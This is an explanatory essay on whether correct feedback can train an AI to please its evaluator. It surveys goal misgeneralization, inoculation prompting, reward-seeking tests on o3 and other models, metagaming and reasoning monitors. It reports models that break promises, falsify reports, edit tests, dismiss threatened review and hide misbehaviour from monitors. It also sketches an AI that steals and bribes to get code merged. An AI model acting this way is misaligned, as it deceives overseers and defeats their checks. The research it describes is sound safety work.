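In their main experiment, Baines and colleagues observed what had been only a possibility. The training data were identical and correct by both standards, so they were compatible with opposite motives, and the starting point determined which motive resulted.

But neither motive was to win approval. A clerk can follow the charter or maximise profit by reading the skills and prices in front of it, without any idea of who will score its choice. A motive to please depends on some representation of the evaluator, so earlier reading might affect it differently.

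The charter model might even have been trying to please. After reading thousands of documents about clerks who apply the charter exactly, it could have concluded that whoever scores a clerk wants the charter followed. It would then choose the charter's crew in conflict cases to win approval. Those cases can show whether a model follows the charter or pursues profit, but not whether it cares about the charter itself or thinks its evaluator does.

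Having a model read about its developers' aims, in the hope that it will learn to help, runs into the same problem. Suppose the assistant has read that its developers want it to report every bug it finds. An assistant that wants to help learns what would be helpful, but one that wants to please learns what is likely to win approval. Højmark and colleagues use documents to change what models believe their grader rewards. Their experiments include approval as a motive, and they found that the tendency to side with the grader trended upward throughout reinforcement learning. The models' earlier reading didn't prevent this, although mistakes in the scoring may have contributed.

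A more direct test would train one copy of a model on documents about assistants that report what they find even when the evaluator would rather not hear it, and another copy on documents about assistants that seek approval. Both copies would then receive the same correct feedback. If they then behaved differently on flaws that the engineer misses, the earlier training would have settled the motive in at least that case.

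### Changing what the same answers teach

Developers can also influence what a model learns during fine-tuning without changing the answers it trains on. In *inoculation prompting*, they train the model on examples with an added instruction that asks for an unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. This often makes the model show less of that trait.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals, and the model learned both habits. In a second run with the same answers, they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each example, and the model afterwards answered in English but still often used capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training does less to change the model's general habits.

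In a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment much closer to the case of a never-mistaken evaluator. They trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on maths problems in which a user proposed an answer. The user was always right, so agreeing with the user always meant giving the correct answer. The model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. The training answers probably encouraged this, because they began with praise and agreement before any working.

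When the training prompts told the model that the user was correct, it later agreed with wrong answers less often. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

Inoculation can also leave the unwanted trait in place in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that misbehaviour can return when a later prompt contains cues from training, such as the original instruction. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the contexts more clearly by inventing a new word. They used midtraining documents to teach a model that this word marks a special setting where AIs may misbehave, then trained it to give risky advice in that setting. Outside the setting, it gave risky advice in 21% of tests, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same prompts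 but without the documents. Ordinary inoculation prompting produced an even lower rate, and prompts resembling the special setting increased the bad behaviour even without the word.

Documents alone may not be enough to inoculate a model. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained a model on about 56,000 documents presenting cheating on tests as compatible with good behaviour, but training on cheating still led to wider misbehaviour. Documents can also have unintended effects. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) shows that they can link two behaviours, so that later fine-tuning on one brings out the other. The second behaviour may hardly appear before that fine-tuning, so a developer who tests the model straight after midtraining could easily miss it.

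## Whether a difference that appears only outside training matters

If neither simplicity nor earlier training can tell us which motive a model has, a developer may ask why the difference matters. The code-checking assistant gave the right answer on every piece of training code, and so far an assistant trying to help would have behaved the same way as one trying to please.

People who say the difference does not matter have one of three reasons. Some think that two motives that have never led to different behaviour are the same motive. Others accept that the motives differ, but expect the assistant's real work to resemble its training so closely that the difference never shows. Still others expect it to show, but trust further feedback to correct it.

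All of them are right if the engineer would judge every program correctly, but Theorem 5.2 assumes the engineer would misjudge at least one. How much the motive matters therefore depends on how far a real evaluator falls short of perfect judgment.

### What the model would do

A glass that nobody ever drops is still fragile, because it would break if somebody dropped it. A model's motives similarly concern what it would do, even in situations that never arise.

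A neural network's trained weights determine how it would respond to any input, or with what probabilities, including inputs it has never received. So an assistant that learned to help and one that learned to please already differ after 10,000 identical verdicts, before either receives a program with a well-hidden flaw.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the goals under which the agent's action in each training situation was the best one available. How a goal values situations outside training doesn't affect whether it belongs to the set, so two goals in the set can agree throughout training and disagree in every other situation.

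They also prove that, under certain assumptions, most goals in this set would lead an agent to avoid shutdown in a new situation. If the agent could instead keep returning to any of nine other states, at least nine in ten of the goals would have this effect. But they assume that training picks a goal from the set at random, and the objections to counting arguments apply here as well, so the percentage is less useful than their definition of the set.

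Someone who thinks only behaviour is real can accept all of this, since what the assistant would do with an unseen program is also behaviour. They only have to concede that the training record doesn't contain all of the assistant's behaviour.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal from correct rewards

The best-known example is CoinRun, the coin-collecting game mentioned earlier. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the agent 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

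They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. The reward had been correct throughout. In another of their games, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not determined whether the goal was the colour or the shape.

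A third game rewarded the agent only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was always worthwhile. When keys were plentiful and chests scarce, the agent still tended to collect every key before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case that is closer to pleasing. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. With a new partner that always took a wrong order, it still followed and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its penalties. In training, copying a reliable partner had worked as well as doing the task, much as predicting the engineer works as well as checking the code.

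Shah and colleagues also imagine an AI that writes changes to software, which programmers accept by clicking "merge". The AI wants the clicks, and at first the best way to get them is to write useful code. Once it is capable enough, it steals money and bribes people to click. The researchers consider this story quite implausible as written, but a training record full of useful code wouldn't rule it out.

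These examples show that correct rewards can produce the wrong goal. They don't show how often this happens, because, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, researchers designed most of them to go wrong. The game-playing agents also had no need to represent an evaluator. The CoinRun agent learned to go right, which is a habit about the game's levels, so it is better evidence that an AI can fail to learn to help than that it will learn to please instead.

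Later work extends the result to language models and measures how many training cases must distinguish the right goal from the wrong one to prevent it. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every multiple-choice question in the biased training set was option A, and the model learned to choose by position instead of correctness. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), agents given standard training kept the wrong goal in two of three maze games until about 10% of levels distinguished the two goals. In the third game, about 1% was enough.

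They explain that rare cases barely affect the average score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the two goals call for different behavior in only 1% of levels, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible score can therefore produce an agent with the wrong goal. If the two goals never differ in training, that agent loses nothing.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues did better with a method that looks for levels where the agent's score falls furthest below what it could have been, and trains on them more often. In some games this worked even when far fewer than 1% of levels revealed the difference. But the method assumes a reliable reward in those levels, and an engineer who misses hidden flaws can't supply one.

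### Work that people can't fully check

Some AI models are used only on cases like those in training. If the engineer's colleagues submit only short programs that she could judge, an assistant that learned to please will serve them as well as one that learned to help.

But people gain most from an AI when it does work they can't do or check themselves, which is also the work a careful developer may have left out of training. Even when the tasks stay the same, the world around them can change. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when meeting where she preferred always meant meeting in a restaurant. The AI's developers would have had to think of a pandemic to notice that meeting where Alice preferred and meeting in a restaurant were different goals.

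Suppose the code-checking assistant checks 1,000 new pieces of code, 50 of which contain flaws that the engineer would miss. The assistant can find every flaw. It reports all 50 flawed pieces if it is motivated to help, and none of them if it is motivated to please.

A manager who compared the two assistants by the engineer's ratings would keep the wrong one. The pleasing assistant always agrees with her, so it still scores 1,000 out of 1,000. The helping assistant's score falls to 950, because she thinks it raised 50 false alarms.

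How much this matters depends on how common such flaws are and what each one costs. Let *p* be the probability that the assistant has a pleasing motive, *N* the number of pieces it checks, *q* the share with a flaw the engineer would miss, and *c* the cost of missing one. If the team follows up everything the assistant reports, and nobody else would have caught these flaws, then:

expected extra harm = *p* × *N* × *q* × *c*

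An observer who thinks helping three times as likely as pleasing, and ignores other motives, has *p* = 25%. For 1,000 pieces of code, the expected extra harm is:

| Share of pieces with a flaw she misses | At $100 per flaw | At $10,000 per flaw | At $1,000,000 per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.1% (1 piece) | $25 | $2,500 | $250,000 |
| 5% (50 pieces) | $1,250 | $125,000 | $12.5 million |
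| 20% (200 pieces) | $5,000 | $500,000 | $50 million |

The difference between the motives may not be worth investigating for a team that writes small internal tools. But in a payment system, one missed flaw in 1,000 pieces of code can matter more than 50 missed flaws elsewhere. So knowing that deployment mostly resembles training isn't reassuring by itself, because the few exceptions may cause the most harm.

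The share of such flaws could also rise after the developers first measure it. An attacker who discovers that the assistant agrees with whatever the engineer would say has a reason to plant the kinds of flaws she misses.

### How well past behaviour predicts new behaviour

A developer might hope to predict what the assistant will do with those 50 pieces by studying its record closely. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves limits on how well such predictions can work. It considers an AI that chooses whatever its own model of the world predicts will work best. In familiar conditions, that model correctly predicts the effects of the AI's choices. An observer sees those choices and their results, and wants to know what the AI will choose after something changes.

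The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. It knows exactly how well each treatment works for its current patients. It then has to treat people who take a second drug that sets their blood pressure to a particular level.

Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that both fit everything the observer has seen. In the first, B works for 80% of the new patients and A for 20%. In the second, B works for 40% and A for 80%. An AI with the first model chooses B and an AI with the second chooses A, but which model the AI has can't be determined from any amount of data about the old patients.

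Sometimes an observer can rule out a choice, and their Theorem 1 states exactly when. If each outcome is simply good or bad and the AI knows nothing else about the patient, the observer can be sure that it won't choose A when:

Pr(this blood pressure and a good outcome, given B) + Pr(this blood pressure and a bad outcome, given A) > 1

In the example the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the observer can't rule out A. The sum for ruling out B is only 0.2.

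Both terms count only people who had this blood pressure in the original data. If these people made up half of the patients or fewer under each treatment, neither term can exceed 0.5 and the sum can't exceed 1. An observer can therefore rule out a choice in the new condition only if that condition was already common. Flaws that the engineer misses were absent from the assistant's training.

Observing the AI in more environments can narrow the range of possible choices. But if the AI learns only that something has changed, not how, the observer can't rule out any choice, whatever the record contains (Theorem 3).

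So far, the observer has known what the AI is trying to achieve and has been uncertain only about the AI's model of the world. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that pursues a stand-in for the measured outcome, which is closer to the choice between helping and pleasing. Without some assumption about how the stand-in relates to the measured outcome, the observer again can't rule out anything from the record. Suppose the observer knows that when the measured outcome is good, the AI's own standard is met at least 90% of the time. The observer can then bound the AI's expected advantage from choosing B over A, but less tightly than before. On a scale from −1 to 1, that advantage could be as low as −0.64, compared with −0.4 when the observer knows the goal.

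These theorems concern what an observer can establish from behaviour alone. Someone who also knows how the developers built the model, or can examine its internal workings, may be able to predict more.

### Whether further feedback closes the gap

Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* describes when retraining would be enough to deal with an AI's bad behaviour outside training. He calls a situation *low-stakes* if no small group of decisions matters much, so that people care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. In such a situation, the AI may behave badly on unfamiliar cases for a while, but retraining on those cases corrects it before the damage adds up.

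He puts this as a target for the total loss compared with an AI that does what people want. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions before retraining can take effect, and *T* the total number of decisions. Leaving out a constant factor, the target is:

total loss ≤ ρ × *k* × √*T*

If a decision can cost at most $10 and retraining takes effect after 10 decisions, the limit on total losses over 10,000 decisions is $10,000, or $1 each. Over a million decisions it is $100,000, or 10 cents each. The average loss shrinks as the AI keeps learning. Christiano expects neural networks to behave roughly like this, though the known proofs cover only simpler learning problems. If one decision can cost a billion dollars, the same formula allows a loss that no company could survive.

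Even in a low-stakes setting, the argument assumes that feedback on the new cases measures what people care about, and the engineer's feedback doesn't. If the developers try to keep the assistant honest by retraining it on her ratings of the 1,000 new pieces, they penalise a helping assistant for each of the 50 flaws it reported and never penalise a pleasing one. If her errors follow a pattern, an assistant that left its original training with a helping motive could then learn to please.

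The assistant may be able to convince her by pointing to the faulty line. That removes the penalty for helping but doesn't add one for pleasing, because she would also have approved if the assistant had called the code correct.

The team will discover some flaws later. Suppose 10 of the 50 cause crashes within a year, and the team traces each crash to its source and corrects the rating. The corrected ratings reward helping more than predicting the engineer's first impression. But an assistant that learned to predict what she will think a year later would be rated just as well as one that learned to help, and it would still not mention the other 40 flaws.

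Correction can also come too late to prevent harm. Shah and colleagues trained an agent that earned reward by chopping down trees and kept learning as it acted, with no chance to start over. Trees grew back faster when more were left standing. As the agent got better at chopping, it usually cut down all the trees, then earned almost nothing for a long time before learning to chop sustainably. In versions where trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone, it cut down every tree and never recovered. The reward was accurate throughout, but the agent's growing skill led it into a situation it hadn't learned to handle.

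Even in a world that Christiano imagines, with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps, an AI could do enormous harm if people couldn't understand the steps. A later reviewer of his post considers existing techniques good enough to declare the low-stakes problem solved. That may be right where people can tell good work from bad, but the engineer can't do so in the case of the 50 hidden flaws.

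Accurate and timely feedback might still correct only the cases it covers. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a small language model a mixture of three behaviours, each of which was to answer questions labelled with years up to a cutoff (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refuse questions labelled with later years. At first the model mostly used the 2024 cutoff. Training on questions labelled 2025 moved it mostly to the 2025 cutoff, and training on questions labelled 2026 moved it to the 2026 cutoff. Each round corrected the model's responses for the year it covered, but accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero.

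The researchers had built this model not to answer questions from 2027 under any of its three behaviours, so the result shows that retraining can fail, but not how often it does. An assistant that aims to please could still fail in a similar way. Each time the team discovered a type of flaw, the assistant would start reporting that type and keep ignoring the rest.

Barzdukas and colleagues also show that feedback on which two behaviours tie can still increase the lead of one over the other. In a simplified model, an AI mixes several fixed behaviours, and training adjusts a preference score for each. The score for behaviour *i* changes at the rate:

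*wᵢ* × (*rᵢ* − *R*)

Here *wᵢ* is the behaviour's current share of the mixture, *rᵢ* its average reward and *R* the average reward of the whole mixture. Suppose helping and pleasing both earn the maximum reward while a careless behaviour earns less. The bracket is then positive and identical for both, so whichever has the larger share gains faster. If pleasing starts at 40% and helping at 20%, the ratio between them stays two to one, but pleasing's lead grows from 20 percentage points to about 33 as the careless behaviour nearly disappears. More feedback that both motives satisfy may therefore strengthen the motive the AI already has, as it did for the clerks that trained on ambiguous voyages.

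### A pleasing model that expects to be checked

A model that wants approval might keep behaving well long after training ends. It may never be certain that training has ended, and even if it is certain, people may still be watching. OpenAI counts a monitor of a model in use among the graders whose approval the model may seek.

Redwood Research distinguishes two ways such a model could treat its uncertainty about whether it is in training. A *conditioning* model acts as though it is in training, however strong the evidence against it. Even if it puts the chance of being in training at 1%, it does what would score well there. A *non-conditioning* model gives approval less weight as it becomes more confident that nobody is scoring it, so its other motives increasingly determine what it does.

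There is some reason to expect a model to relax when it thinks training is over. Training discourages this, because the model will sometimes be wrong and lose points. But this pressure is weak if nothing in training makes the model as confident that it is in real use as real use does.

The conditioning kind is only partly reassuring for the engineer. It won't suddenly stop trying once her supervision ends, but expecting a check improves its behaviour only on the things the check would catch. It acts as if she is about to score it, so it gives the verdict she would approve and still calls the 50 flawed pieces correct.

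Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* predicts that models of this kind will do "Potemkin work", which looks good wherever someone might check it and is poor elsewhere. It also predicts that AI safety research will suffer more than research on making AI more capable, because researchers can often test a capability with a benchmark, while a safety argument can look convincing even when it is wrong.

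It nevertheless considers these models notably safer than schemers because they are often easy to satisfy, each run mostly pursues its own score, and their reward-seeking tends to expose them early. A non-conditioning model with some good motives might do better work when it believes nobody is scoring it. Finding out how a particular model would behave requires experiments that vary what it believes about its evaluator.

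## Testing which motive a trained model has

A helping motive and a pleasing motive lead to different choices only when the model believes that the most helpful response differs from the one that would get the most approval. A test of motive therefore has to ensure that the model believes the two differ, not just that the testers know it.

Suppose the engineer's colleagues plant a flaw that she would miss, then ask the code-checking assistant about the program. The assistant's answer reveals its motive only if it finds the flaw and expects her to miss it. If it expects her to notice the flaw, or guesses that her colleagues are doing the scoring, it will report the flaw whether it wants to help or to please.

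Most of the evidence developers already have does not meet this requirement. A model that wants approval will behave well wherever it expects that to win approval, which includes most safety tests. Qi and colleagues (2026), for example, describe a reward-seeking model that looked normal in chat evaluations. High ratings are even weaker evidence, because such a model is trying to get them.

Asking a model which motive it has doesn't settle the question, because the model may shape its answer to suit the reader. If people like to hear that an assistant wants to help, a model that wants to help and a model that wants to please will both say so. An admission of wanting approval is more informative than a denial, because a model that wants to please has little reason to make one up, though models can be wrong about their own motives.

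### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, designed an experiment that changes what a model believes its evaluator wants. They expected that simply stating the evaluator's preference in the prompt would fail. The preferences were invented and often implausible, so the model might not believe them, and a capable model might realise it was being tested.

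Instead, they fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, written as if the preference were real. The documents described what people and evaluators wanted but never showed AI models acting on the preference, because the model could then have just copied that behaviour.

Changing one belief at a time didn't work. In an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law favouring a particular coding style. The model inferred that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a helpful model that learns that the evaluator rewards a style may conclude that users like it too.

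So each set of documents put two parties in conflict. The main version goes like this:

1. Choose a coding habit that makes no difference to whether the code works. In Python, for instance, a programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on about 9,200 documents. Half describe an evaluator that rewards comprehensions, and half describe users who prefer loops.
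3. Fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = (rate of comprehensions when the evaluator wants them and users don't) − (rate when users want them and the evaluator doesn't)

| What the model's style depends on | First copy | Second copy | Gap |
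|---|---|---|---|
| What it thinks the evaluator rewards | Comprehensions | Loops | Positive |
| What it thinks users want | Loops | Comprehensions | Negative |
| Neither | Its usual mix | Its usual mix | Near zero |

A positive gap is evidence of pleasing and a negative gap is evidence of helping, provided the model doesn't represent users as its evaluators. A chatbot trained on users' ratings might well represent them that way, and then following users' taste would be a form of pleasing.

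A gap near zero isn't evidence for either motive. The model may want to help and think that the person asking doesn't care about loops. Or it may not have adopted the beliefs in the documents. That could happen with an unfamiliar model, because the researchers had to adjust their documents and training method many times before the test worked reliably.

### The evaluator's growing influence on o3

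Højmark and colleagues ran the test on four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, versions saved at different points in one training run. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. From each checkpoint they fine-tuned 36 models, covering three coding habits and every pairing of four parties: the evaluator, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law.

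Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the evaluator's favour grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever party the evaluator was compared with. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the model hadn't merely become more responsive to preferences in general. But on one set of tasks involving ethical dilemmas, the gap between the evaluator and users more likely shrank than grew.

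Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tried a choice that people care about. The model had to finish a programming task that required a certain file-editing tool. To get the access it needed, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It could keep the promise and fail the task, or break the promise and finish. One set of documents described an evaluator that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, and the other set swapped them. The early and late checkpoints broke the promise this often:

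| Checkpoint | Evaluator rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Evaluator rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the beliefs roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. The same pattern appeared in a second scenario, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator.

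The late checkpoint broke its promise at about the same rate before it had read any of the documents, so the 87% does not show that the documents taught it to lie. Learning that the evaluator rewards finishing left the rate about where it was, while learning that the evaluator rewards honesty cut it to 9%. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, probably because both discussed honesty and promises at length. The evidence for a pleasing motive is therefore the difference between the two copies' rates, rather than either rate alone.

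The 9% result also suggests that ordinary safety tests can mislead. Someone who saw only that copy would have watched it keep its word in 91% of runs and might have concluded that it valued honesty.

The late checkpoint might score higher on this test only because it brings up the documents more often when it reasons about a coding task. To check, the researchers kept only the runs in which the model correctly recalled someone's preference. In these runs, the late checkpoint still favoured the evaluator more than the early one did, but at most 1.1% of early runs qualified on each of the ten sets of tasks that the researchers had added to their original four. A growing motive to please still seems the best explanation, though the evidence comes from a single training run.

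### Trying the test on models with known aims

A test that always pointed to the evaluator would also have produced much of this result. To rule that out, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to please the evaluator, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right party for all three. For the model trained to please the evaluator, the gap between the evaluator and users was 81 percentage points.

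On three other sets of tasks, the test still worked for the models trained to please the evaluator and the leadership, but the model trained to please users scored slightly on the evaluator's side on all three. This error matters most here because it could make a model that cares about users look as if it cares about approval. When asked directly whom it served, the same model had named users 82% of the time, so its answers didn't match what its coding style suggested.

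The researchers attribute the result to the model rather than the test. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the evaluator, and training it to please users moved the gap towards users on all four sets of tasks, but not always far enough to favour them. This explanation is reasonable, and it implies that the change in the gap from one version of a model to another is more reliable than the sign of the gap in a single version.

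These three models may also have been easy cases. They learned their aims from a fairly small number of examples whose written reasoning stated the aim openly. A motive that emerges over a long training run could be harder to detect.

Redwood Research supplied two harder cases, models whose training on programming tasks had taught them to cheat by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared each with its original version. The average gap in the evaluator's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, another open model. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the first model in particular seems to have picked up a general interest in what the evaluator wants. But these figures cover only comprehensions and loops, so they don't show how much more often either model would deceive anyone.

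None of these results comes from a never-mistaken evaluator. Redwood's models were rewarded for cheating, and o3's real evaluators weren't perfect either. The study shows that researchers can tell the two motives apart, at least roughly, and that the motive to please can grow during training. It doesn't show what would have happened if approval had always matched helpfulness. The ship-dispatch experiment and the one that trained on honest code solutions don't show this either, because neither varied what the model believed about its evaluator.

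Someone could combine these approaches by training a model on feedback that independent checks had found to be correct, saving checkpoints before and after training, and running the belief test on both. If the gap moved towards the evaluator, a motive to please would have grown even though the feedback never favoured it. No movement would be somewhat reassuring, but only for the kinds of task tested.

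The study has other limits. The tasks were mostly short, and a model may recall its new beliefs less reliably in longer ones. Something outside the four parties, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, could influence the model more than any of them. Fine-tuning on thousands of documents may also change a model in unintended ways, and the researchers didn't compare the models broadly before and after.

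### When the model recognises the test

Højmark and colleagues also tried the version they had expected to fail, in which the prompt states what each party prefers. It worked when they told a model outright whom to please. Without that instruction, they detected some reward-seeking in both the early and late checkpoints of o3, but not the consistent growth they had found with the document method.

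They think the main reason is that the late checkpoint reasons more about the test's purpose. A request for ten lines of Python doesn't usually mention a conflict between an evaluator and a company's leadership. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, wrote in one run: "maybe this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI?" When the conflict was in the user's message, two of GPT-5.5's gaps favoured the evaluator by 19 and 40 points. Adding one line that encourages a model to think about being tested changed them to 9 and 5 points against the evaluator.

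A model might side with users because it thinks the real evaluators want it to. Its choice would then look like helping, even though its motive was to please. Siding with users is therefore not evidence for either motive unless the researchers can show that the model believed the stated conflict between users and evaluators.

Models can become more aware of tests without being trained to. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) measured how often o3 mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment. In alignment tests, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during o3's capabilities training, which included no alignment tasks. The rate stayed at zero in tests of its abilities, so the model had not simply started mentioning tests everywhere.

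They use the word *metagaming* for any reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given. In samples of real traffic, they confirmed it in only about 0.01% of internal conversations with OpenAI's coding tool and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. An artificial test may therefore prompt far more thinking about evaluators than everyday work does, so a model's behaviour in the test may not be typical.

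The document method avoids the most obvious cue, because the coding task contains no mention of a conflict. The researchers searched about 21,000 of o3's runs for signs that it doubted the documents and found none. They found one in about 26,000 runs of the models trained to cheat. But the search could catch only doubts that a model wrote down, and the researchers expect more capable models might notice that someone has tampered with their beliefs.

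### Offering a reward for unwanted behaviour

Redwood Research proposes another approach, called an *honest test*. Developers put the AI in an isolated system, truthfully tell it that it has full control of its own weights and training there, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. They don't hide that taking the reward may stop them from releasing the AI.

A model that cares only about its reward in the current task should accept a reward for unwanted behaviour, because it loses nothing it values if its developers later decide not to use it. A model with a helping motive should decline if it understands that the behaviour is unwanted. But a schemer should also decline, because it has a strong reason to hide its motive. Redwood Research adds the *influence-seeker*, which wants to remain in use as an end in itself and would also give up the reward to avoid detection.

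Accepting the offer is therefore evidence that a model wants approval as an end in itself, while declining is weak evidence that it wants to help. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer assigns a 75% probability to a model wanting to help, 15% to its wanting approval as an end and 10% to its wanting approval as a means, and that models with these motives would decline 99%, 30% and 95% of the time. After a refusal, the probability that the model wants to help rises to 84%. The probability that it wants approval as an end falls to 5%, but the probability that it wants approval as a means rises slightly, to 11%. The test mostly screens out models that want approval as an end, because those that want it as a means decline almost as often as models that want to help.

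The 30% figure allows for the possibility that the model distrusts the offer. A model that wants reward may suspect that its developers will step in as soon as it misbehaves and train it to stop, which they have good reason to do. Developers could reduce this distrust by building a record of keeping their word or by training the model to believe them. If they instead train the model until it passes the test, it may learn only that such offers are never real.

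A simpler experiment shows how hard the results are to interpret. In *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, researchers asked o3 checkpoints for a number and hinted that a different kind of number would earn the reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or OpenAI's released o3, even when the researchers wrote the hint in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable.

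The researchers then tried two warnings: that following the hint would be misaligned, and that people would review the model's reasoning whenever it followed the hint. In both cases, the late checkpoint still followed the hint some of the time. This rules out the most innocent explanation, that the model had misread what the researchers wanted.

One commenter argued that this amounted to an honest test and that the model's failure was revealing, because a schemer would avoid such obvious bait and only something close to a pure reward-seeker would take it. One of the researchers disagreed, because the model often reasoned its way to the conclusion that it wouldn't be caught or that the developers secretly wanted it to follow the hint. About the threat of review, it wrote, "So they purposely mention to scare but there is no actual human review." The researcher also doubted that a schemer would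 bother to hide such minor misbehaviour, which in practice wouldn't delay a model's release.

The researcher's argument is the stronger one. The result can show that a model wants approval for its own sake only if the model believed the offer and understood the downside, and o3 often seems to have done neither. The result is still evidence against a reliable motive to help, because a model that looks for reasons to think a clear instruction is a bluff isn't giving much weight to what the person asked for.

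### Reading the model's reasoning

Reading what the model writes before it answers may be simpler. The o3 transcript about odd and even numbers, for instance, left little doubt about the model's motive in that run. If a model weighed the user's interests against the evaluator's approval in its reasoning, and then gave up the approval, that would be similarly good evidence that it was trying to help.

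Most reasoning doesn't show a model's motive clearly. On tasks that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints wrote about satisfying an evaluator in 30–32% of runs but acted to satisfy one in 39–42%. An AI model labelled the runs, and the researchers call its labels noisy, so the exact size of the gap means little. But the gap suggests that models sometimes act on a belief about the evaluator without writing it down.

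A mention of the evaluator also doesn't prove that the evaluator affected the answer. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) gives the example of a model that chooses option D, then learns that an automatic grader awards the most points for D, and cites this to justify its choice. The explanation sounds like an admission that the grader influenced the model, but the transcript can't show whether it did. Similarly, the code-checking assistant might write "the engineer will object to this bug" about a bug that it would have reported anyway.

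Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3's reasoning about rewards often covered so many possibilities that they couldn't tell which one had determined the answer. Some of its vocabulary had also drifted, with words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" used for whoever might be scoring it. The researchers noticed this only after reading many transcripts by hand.

A lack of reasoning about evaluators is also ambiguous evidence of a model's motive. In the scenario about falsified reports, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs at the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The safety training in between may have given the model better motives, or it may have taught the model not to state its thoughts about evaluators. OpenAI's researchers say they are still working on how to distinguish the two.

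The second possibility is realistic. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) summarises several studies of how written reasoning can stop being useful for oversight. In one, models penalised for bad reasoning during reinforcement learning still cheated, but their reasoning looked harmless. In another, models left their misbehaviour out of their reasoning after only reading documents that described a monitor. The survey also cites evaluations in which most leading models were fairly easy to monitor. So reading the reasoning is worthwhile, particularly if nobody has trained the model to make it look good.

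### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine the network's internal activity. One common tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to detect a particular piece of information in that activity. Højmark and colleagues cite two results of this kind from Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, silent reasoning about graders increased during training.

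An assistant that wants to help may also know that someone is scoring it, so finding a representation of the evaluator isn't evidence for either motive. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their study, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore treat these as results about awareness and not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

Changing the representation and seeing what happens is more informative. Anthropic's researchers did this with Claude Fable 5 by pushing its internal activity away from the pattern associated with graders. The model's behaviour changed and its reward in training went down, so something about that pattern had been helping it score well. This is evidence that the model was using its representation of the evaluator. It doesn't yet show that the model would choose approval over helpfulness, because thinking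 about how someone will check the work can also help it find out what they want.

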